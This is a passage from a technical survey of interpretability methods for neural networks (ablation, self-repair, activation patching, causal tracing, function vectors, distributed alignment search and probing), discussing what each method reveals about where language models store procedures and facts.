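Later layers still need an input from a removed unit, so researchers remove it by replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of reference inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on a different, randomly chosen input.

Setting a neuron to zero is often a poor way to ablate it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on true statements and 6 on false ones, and later layers use the difference to judge truth. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 7, which removes the difference. Zero is seven times as far below that mean as 6 is, so zero ablation may make the model more confident that a false statement is false. Resampling sets the neuron to 8 or 6 at random, so on a true statement it reverses the signal half the time and changes nothing otherwise. A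 researcher therefore has to average over many runs.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. A dose of 1 is the unit's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between the true and false versions of a prompt, and −1 is the activation from the opposite version. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −7 for a true statement and +7 for a false one. Two researchers who both report "removing" the neuron could therefore have run very different experiments.

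Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference sentence has a name in the same place, the average activation still carries the information that a name belongs there. The choice of reference inputs therefore helps determine which part of a procedure the ablation tests.

### Necessity, sufficiency and spare parts

Researchers can test whether a unit is necessary for a learned procedure by removing it, and whether it is sufficient by removing everything else. If the network has redundant units, a unit can be sufficient without being necessary, because others can carry out the procedure when it is removed.

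Suppose a network answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and only parts A and B contribute to its accuracy. Let D(A) be the percentage points lost by removing A, and D(A,B) the percentage points lost by removing both.

| How the parts work | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answers half of the questions | 45 | 45 | 90 | 0 |
| Either can answer all of them | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
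| Every answer needs both | 90 | 90 | 90 | −90 |

The last column is the interaction term. It is zero when the losses add up, positive when the parts can stand in for each other, and negative when they depend on each other. In the second case, a researcher who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. A sufficiency test would show that A can do the job alone, but not that B can too.

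Testing every pair is laborious, since even a model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs. Pairwise tests would also miss a part that matters only after two others have been removed.

### A circuit with backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the first detailed studies of a procedure in a real language model, found spare parts in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The study tested the model on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which should continue with "Anna", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 in logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities.

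A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven roles, that carries out this procedure.

| Role | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that a name has appeared before |
| Previous-token heads | Record at each token which token came before it |
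| Induction heads | Use that record to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer later heads away from the repeated name (S, the subject) |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name after the main name movers have been removed |

To test whether the circuit's 26 heads were sufficient, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. The circuit retained 87 per cent of the original margin. However, they left all the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are sufficient only in combination with MLPs.

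To test whether the three name movers were necessary, Wang and colleagues removed them all at once. The margin fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads compensated. They added these backups to the circuit, then looked for further gaps by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit were complete, the removals would affect both equally. For some sets of heads, the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, so the circuit still left out parts of the model that contributed to the task.

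Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a new kind of error. The procedure depends on detecting a repeated name, so it should fail more often when both names appear twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead. The model's procedure therefore works for a narrower range of sentences than the grammatical rule does.

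*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) analyses the heads' weights and reports that the name movers and negative name movers each carry out many relations besides copying names. So although the behaviour is causally localised in a small share of the heads, removing those heads would probably disturb other behaviour.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding backup heads without testing every pair. The method removes a known set of heads, then measures how much more damage removing each remaining head does than it did in the intact model. This increase captures every interaction between that head and the removed set, including those among three or more heads. Calculating it takes only two measurements per head, plus two shared by all heads.

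On their version of the indirect-object task, removing the three name movers changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together, a positive interaction like the one in the second row of the table above. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

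### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network learns to manage without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case.

One study compared two measures of a layer's importance on factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the answer's score. The total effect is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer can spread to others. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less.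 In the middle of the network, these responses together offset about 70 per cent of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested the removal of individual heads on ordinary text and found that the repair was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the normalisation of the residual stream rather than from any spare mechanism. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size enlarges everything that remains.

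Ahmad and colleagues question whether the rest involves one. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually and measured how later neurons and directions responded. A backup that switches on after a failure should do little until the signal drops far enough. Most of the responses followed a straight line instead:

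contribution = own + γ × dose

If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the later part contributes −2 in normal operation, 1 when the core signal is absent and 4 when it is reversed. The same rule produces all three values, although the increase can look like a backup switching on. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the core signal in this way. Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights.

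The same analysis covered ten heads in the indirect-object circuit, and seven fitted the rule, all as counterweights. This conflicts with Gong and colleagues' account of dormant backups. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that four of their eight backups behaved much like name movers before any ablation, which also suggests that they were not fully dormant. But the straight line holds only within the normal range of activations, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights already pointed to words about truth or falsity, so their results don't show that all self-repair works this way.

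The disagreement matters for where procedures are stored, because a component that offsets another need not contain a second copy of the procedure. On either account, removing one part at a time gives a misleading estimate of what that part normally does. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-2 XL. After ten heads that retrieve information were removed, the network recovered 0.97 logits, 0.51 of which came from larger contributions by the remaining components.

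### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

The small networks in the previous section added numbers with a compact trigonometric algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a less tidy method in language models trained on ordinary text. They mainly studied Meta's Llama3-8B, giving it short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =".

The researchers first identified the heads and MLPs that mattered by swapping in activations from other arithmetic problems. A few heads move the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit of heads and MLPs kept 96 per cent of the model's performance on a measure based on the correct answer's score. Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high performance on one operation. Roughly 45 per cent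 of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of a single input, such as whether it is even. No one rule can do the subtraction, but several together can single out an answer. For example, if a second neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

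Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into rule types of this kind and tested the types by ablation. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on sums outside the rule's range. Much of the accuracy remained, as would be expected if several rules support each answer. Removing neurons from several of the rules that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

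Arithmetic here is localised if a few thousand neurons counts as local, but it is distributed among those neurons, with no single neuron or rule doing the calculation. It is less certain whether this amounts to "no algorithm". The researchers defined the rule types themselves and counted a neuron as following a rule if its activity matched the rule's predictions closely enough. A larger algorithm could look like a set of separate rules when examined one neuron at a time. Other researchers have found trigonometric features in language models that do addition, but Nikankin and colleagues consider these features only part of the mechanism.

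### Separating recitation from reasoning

Ablation can also remove directions in the weights instead of whole neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) chose which directions to remove by their curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

A memorised passage can depend heavily on a direction that hardly any other text uses. If the curvature of the loss along that direction is 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the others, the average is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction whose curvature is 1 for every text. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore damage recitation more than widely shared abilities.

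To do this, Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight table W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = sum of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each piece reads one input direction, vⱼ, and writes to one output direction, uᵢ, with strength Cᵢⱼ. The researchers estimated a piece's curvature by multiplying how strongly ordinary text activates its input direction by how sensitive the loss is to its output direction. They kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature and deleted the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, they edited two of the three MLP weight tables in layers 23 to 25.

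| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The loss in mathematics seems to come largely from calculation. In one word problem, the edited model's reasoning was the same as before until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model's score on evaluating Boolean expressions, which combine true and false with "and", "or" and "not", rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent.

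Reasoning and arithmetic are not completely separate. After the edit, accuracy fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent at counting objects and from 70.8 to 62.4 per cent at following navigation instructions. The model scored zero on a test of closing brackets both before and after the edit, so the edit provides no evidence about that procedure.

These results show that arithmetic depends on the deleted directions more than most of the logic tasks do. They don't show that the logic is stored in the remaining directions, since the other layers might perform most of it. Merullo and colleagues also warn against concluding that the model memorises its sums. A precise algorithm that few texts require could also have low average curvature. They expect that further training could restore some of the deleted text, much as brief retraining restored skills in the pruned parity networks.

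### Are capabilities easier to locate than facts?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, claim more generally that capabilities can be localised but individual facts cannot. They worded 1,000 facts in five ways each and tested whether existing methods would find the same units in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for each wording of a fact. The overlap between wordings was highest, at 37.3 per cent, for a method that looks for individual neurons. It was 32.7 per cent for methods that look for layers and 7.2 per cent for methods that look for circuits.

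To locate capabilities, Huang and colleagues scored each neuron by its average influence across a dataset. They split each dataset in two and compared the neurons found using each part. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the overlap was 95.7 per cent in GPT-J and 96.4 per cent in Llama-2-7B.

The comparison is unfair because it uses single prompts for facts but averages over many prompts for capabilities. Suppose a stable component and noise contribute equally to the variation in neurons' scores on a single prompt. Scores from two single prompts will then have a correlation of 0.5. If each score is an average over 800 prompts, the noise nearly vanishes and the correlation rises to 0.999. Averaging alone could therefore produce a large part of the contrast, even if facts and capabilities were equally localised. A fairer test would average over hundreds of wordings of each fact,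 or compare individual maths problems.

The ablations provide little support for the claim either. Llama-2-7B scored 0 on GSM8K before any neurons were removed, so removing the "maths neurons" could not lower its score. Removing them did lower its scores on two sentiment-recognition tests, by 16 and 37 points. Removing the neurons located for sentiment lowered those scores by almost the same amount, 14 and 36 points, even though only about 40 per cent of the neurons in the two sets overlapped.

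Huang and colleagues also trained only the located neurons, which improved performance. But training the sentiment neurons on sentiment data raised the GSM8K score by 24 points, nearly as much as the 25 points from training the maths neurons on maths. Both kinds of training probably taught the model to answer in the expected format. When a looser threshold selected more neurons, training them gave 26.31 per cent on GSM8K, while training an equal number of random neurons gave 23.75 per cent. The high overlap shows that the method finds a stable set of neurons for each dataset, but not that those neurons store a capability.

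Removing units from a network can selectively damage recall of at least some groups of facts. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, looked for units whose weights resembled the model's representation of the word "CEO". In OPT-6.7B, removing the closest 2 per cent cut recall of CEOs' names to 7 per cent, compared with 87 per cent after removing the same number of random units. Recall of national capitals stayed at 100 per cent after the targeted removal. A claim of localisation needs both comparisons, one with random units and one with an unrelated task. However, the test covered a whole category of facts, so it doesn't show whether a single fact can be located.

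### Why damage is weak evidence of storage

Even severe damage may reveal little about where an ability is stored. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight from Llama-7B left the model unable to write sensible text and reduced its scores on standard tests to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm. A 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 values, so it cannot contain everything the model lost. Instead, it helps create one very large activation that later layers depend on.

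Damage can also do harm by adding something disruptive. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight rows of a 27-billion-parameter model's weights held random values more than 200 times their normal overall size. The model then repaired the damaged copy by running code that limited the size of its weights. The repaired rows resembled the originals no more than random numbers would. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from the oversized values, and less from losing what the rows had held.

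A more demanding kind of evidence is a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs ability A but spares B, and another does the reverse. This rules out the possibility that A is harder and so suffers first from any injury. Neuropsychologists have often taken double dissociations as evidence of separate modules. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) showed that this inference can fail by damaging a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damaging some connections impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damaging others did the opposite, but the network had no separate module for either. Concrete words had richer meanings in this network, so they relied more on the connections that turned a rough first guess at a word's meaning into the exact one.

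Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a similar test on a machine whose design is fully known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the chip from an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. But each transistor carries out a small step in some general operation, such as adding two bits, and a game fails if it needs that step. The game itself is a program in memory, and no transistor in the processor stores it. The usual logic of lesion studies would still classify a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs as a Donkey Kong transistor.

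## Causal tracing and patching: restoring activations

Activation patching, a close relative of resampling ablation, copies an activation from one run of a network into another and measures whether the second run's behaviour shifts towards the first's. Because the two runs have different inputs, researchers can test which activations carry the difference between them. Copying an activation from a run that gives the correct answer into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is enough to restore that answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the answer depends on it.

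### Three runs of one model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where language models recall facts. The method uses three runs. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Space Needle" to obscure which building the prompt is about. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore the clean activation for one token at one layer, then let the model compute the rest as usual.

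If P is the probability of the right answer, two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a site = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60 per cent in the clean run, 10 per cent in the corrupted run and 35 per cent with one site restored. The total effect is 50 percentage points and the site's indirect effect is 25, so restoring it recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. The indirect effects of different sites do not add up to the total effect, because the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next. Restoring a token's stream at layer 10 might recover 25 points, and restoring it at layer 11 instead might recover largely the same 25.

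Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. A second strong site was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. At the late site, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

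Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced two models that learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, LLaDA and Dream, and paired each with an ordinary left-to-right model of matching size. They found an early MLP site at the last subject token and a late attention site in all four. This suggests that the early site is not just a result of reading from left to right, which makes the last token of a name the first place where the whole name is available. LLaDA is the better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of the ordinary model in its pair. The early peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence.

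The results differ more with speech. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) played spoken prompts to a model that has an audio encoder in front of its language layers. The effects were spread over the encoder and the language layers, and the first word of the subject's name had the largest effect instead of the last.

### How the setup changes the map

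A causal trace depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied several of these choices one at a time. In one comparison, they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise to it. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL. With swaps, the peak was hardly visible, two to five times lower depending on the other settings. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, however, swaps gave the sharper trace.

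Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information, and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small gives some support for this. On normal sentences, the name movers (the heads that copy the right name to the output) direct 58 per cent of their attention to that name. After a swap, they behave as they would on a normal sentence with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they direct 26 per cent of their attention to the right name and 21 per cent to the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the full margin between the two names after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

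The special role of the last subject token also depends partly on how success is measured. With swapped subjects, the MLPs' effect on the probability of the right answer was 4.33 times as large at the last subject token as at the middle ones. Measured by the difference in logits between the right and wrong answers, the ratio was 1.22. With noise and the logit difference it was 0.77, so the effect was larger at the middle tokens. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide heads that work against the right answer. In the indirect-object task, the swap left the right name with a probability of 3 per cent, so restoring such a head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. As a result, one of the two known heads of this kind went undetected.

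Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together because single layers have little effect. In GPT-2 XL, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers produced peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers in a window work partly in combination, so the effect should be attributed to the whole window. The choice of which token to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, they found at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mention of each name, almost every version of the method found all three. They recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise, measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, and restoring single layers before trying windows.

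The wording of the prompt can change the result even when the method stays the same. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL. The strongest site was in layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are single cases, and Benz and colleagues call for a deeper study. They also observe that the traces tended to fall in the same general region. This suggests that a trace is much better evidence for a claim about the middle of the network than for a claim about one layer, and it fits the low overlap that Huang and colleagues found between the units located for different wordings of a fact.

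More exact patching does not necessarily locate a circuit better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. The benchmark scores each method by how well it ranks the circuit's connections above all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing. Patching every connection separately scored 0.28, while a faster method that estimates the effects of patching from gradients scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. The exact method also tests each connection alone, so it has the same weakness as removing one part at a time.

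### Function vectors

Researchers can apply the same technique to procedures. Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a good model continues "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" with "slow". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry the information about which task to do.

The researchers first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts. The head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the highest scores. The sum of these ten heads' average outputs for one task is called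 the function vector. They added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with shuffled examples and on prompts with no examples.

| Accuracy, averaged over six tasks | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average of the whole stream added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
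| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B) with the function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. After "When I think of *x*, I usually", GPT-J never produced the opposite of *x* without the antonym vector, but it did so 61 per cent of the time with it.

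This is strong causal evidence for where the instruction to do the task is located, but the vector does not contain the procedure for finding antonyms. If simply adding the vector turned a word into its opposite, it would turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". Adding it twice would then change nothing, which is possible only if the vector is zero. Later layers must therefore find the opposite. The vectors also lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, where little computation remains. They compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which names a function so that other code can call it. The ten heads supply this reference, but the experiment does not show where the procedure itself is stored or how many weights it takes up.

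There are also doubts about how general the compact signal is. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors mostly appear at the colon just before an answer. In its experiments with Gemma 3 models, the vectors did not work on prompts without examples. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes the plain sum for treating all the chosen heads as equally important, and uses a learned weight for each head instead.

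### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used patching to study a more demanding procedure. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, with one token for each of the 64 squares. They asked whether the network computes future moves or applies rules of thumb to the current position.

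They started from 900,000 puzzles with one winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted board by changing a single piece or square. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version, since such changes should mostly not affect shallow rules of thumb. Then they copied activations from the corrupted board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

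The first and third moves are the player's, and the second is the opponent's reply. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move will land should already matter when it chooses the first. Patching the activations on this square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's landing square and the corrupted square, the largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

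One attention head in the twelfth layer seems to carry information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. Setting the single attention value that links these squares to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero together. Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they blocked the heads for the third move's piece type from using information from that move's landing square, except to process the move itself, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. A probe could predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

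Together these tests are good evidence that Leela uses look-ahead on hard tactical puzzles. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, or whether it compares several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to describe the algorithm fully. A small part of the network carries information between the two squares, but the heads that follow piece movements are spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers and probably do simpler jobs as well.

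Finding such a mechanism is not enough to predict the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers and found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller and the probe's accuracy fell to 79 per cent. In most cases the right move still ranked first just before the last MLP. The late layers appear to favour safe moves, whereas 87 per cent of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

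### Variables spread over many neurons

Patching whole heads or squares can miss a variable that shares its units with others. The rotated network in the first section copied x₁ and x₂ to separate outputs but mixed them in both hidden units. Suppose its inputs are 3 and 1, and we patch in activations from a run with inputs 7 and 2. Patching hidden unit 1 alone gives the outputs 4.5 and −0.5, which match neither run. To replace x₁ alone, we have to patch along a direction v of length 1:

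new activation = old activation + (p(source) − p(old)) × v

Here p is the size of an activation's component along v. If v is the diagonal direction that carries x₁, the outputs become 7 and 1, as they should.

In a real network, nobody knows v in advance, so distributed alignment search finds it by training. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis as a small causal model, for example that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry, and 30 + 47 does not. If some subspace (a set of directions) holds the carry, patching that subspace from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The method adjusts the directions until these patches produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The share of test examples on which they do is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

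*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method and found directions in a small network that perfectly matched a variable for whether two things are equal. A second variable, for whether one word's meaning entails another's, also matched perfectly, but its subspace broke down into separate representations of the words. A perfect match therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses the hypothesized variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many directions a variable needs, which gives an estimate of how compact the variable's representation is.

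Mueller and colleagues compared this search with other ways of choosing what to patch. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B on two hypothesised variables: the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, and the one carried when adding numbers.

| What the researchers patch | Position of the right choice | Carried one |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 78% (93%) | 52% (66%) |
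| Selected coordinates of the stream | 57% (66%) | 52% (64%) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 56% (66%) | 41% (60%) |
| The whole stream at one token | 49% (69%) | 35% (46%) |

*Average accuracy over layers, with the best layer in brackets.*

The learned directions did much better on the first variable, as expected if the stream's own axes are mostly arbitrary. No method clearly found a variable for the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that straight directions cannot capture. The first explanation would fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that a similar Llama model adds by combining many overlapping rules.

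### Can a patch create the pathway it finds?

A search that tries many directions may find one that controls the output without being part of the network's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this objection, and a network with three hidden units shows how it can happen:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x  and then  output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input to its output through unit 3. Unit 1 also follows the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the diagonal between units 1 and 2, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what it would be if the direction carried x. But the patch leaves unit 3, the normal path, unchanged and instead uses the variation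 in unit 1 to switch on unit 2.

This can easily happen in transformer MLPs, because their hidden layer is usually several times wider than the residual stream it writes to. Most directions in the hidden layer, like unit 1, therefore have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect-object task, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing. To detect such cases, they split a direction into the part that affects the MLP's output and the part that doesn't. They suspect an illusion if patching the first part alone has much less effect than patching the whole direction. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream that passed further checks, so they object only to treating a successful patch as sufficient evidence.

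In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction can fail the test. They applied the test to unit 3 in the three-unit network. Patching the whole unit gives 5, but patching only its readable part gives 1.8. This example is weaker than it looks, because the gap depends on leaving the readable part at less than full length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and expect this to widen the gap, but the output then becomes 5 for both unit 3 and the misleading diagonal. A network with a single output has only one readable direction, so the rescaled test cannot distinguish between any two candidates.

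Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence from GPT-2 small is stronger. The directions in its MLPs had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2 per cent, while the model got 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, the change in the margin between the two names. Wu and colleagues think the search failed to find a variable in the MLPs.

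The two sides largely agree about the mathematics. Makelov and colleagues allow that a patch might work by disturbing one of two signals that normally cancel within a layer, but they think it implausible that this happens in so many layers. In the three-unit network, no input produces the patched state, (3, 2, 1), because without the patch units 1 and 3 are always equal and unit 2 is always off. This matters for the question of storage because a patch that produces such a state shows that a direction can control the output, but further evidence is needed to show that the network normally uses it.

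### From activations to weights

All the runs in a patching experiment use the same weights, and only the activations differ. Patching therefore finds where the difference between two inputs passes through the network, which can be far from the weights that carry out the procedure. Suppose layer 3 adds two numbers and the residual stream then holds the sum until layer 21 outputs it. Restoring the stream at any layer from 3 to 20 would bring back the right answer, but only layer 3 did the addition. Patching also misses whatever the two runs have in common. If both prompts ask for the city where a landmark is, the weights that make the model answer with a city do the same thing in both runs, so patching doesn't detect them.

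In the chess result, one attention value out of about 1.5 million made a large difference, but that value is an activation, and which value matters depends on the squares involved in each puzzle. The same weights in that head compute all 4,096 of its attention values, so the importance of one value on one board doesn't show how many weights look-ahead requires.

Blocking parts of the route gives better evidence of computation than a trace alone. Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, whereas restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Blocking attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. The answer must therefore depend on something the middle MLPs do with the subject's name beyond passing it along. However, each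 MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has about 20 million weights, and the experiment does not show which of them matter. Researchers have changed the weights themselves to test a separate question, whether the traced layers are the best ones to edit.

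## Probing activations and inspecting single neurons

A probe uses a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a bracket is still open. Unlike patching, it doesn't change the activations.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on a large set of labelled inputs and saves the activations at one site, h. Training then fits one number per activation (together called w) and a constant b, so that the formula

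probability that a bracket is open = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

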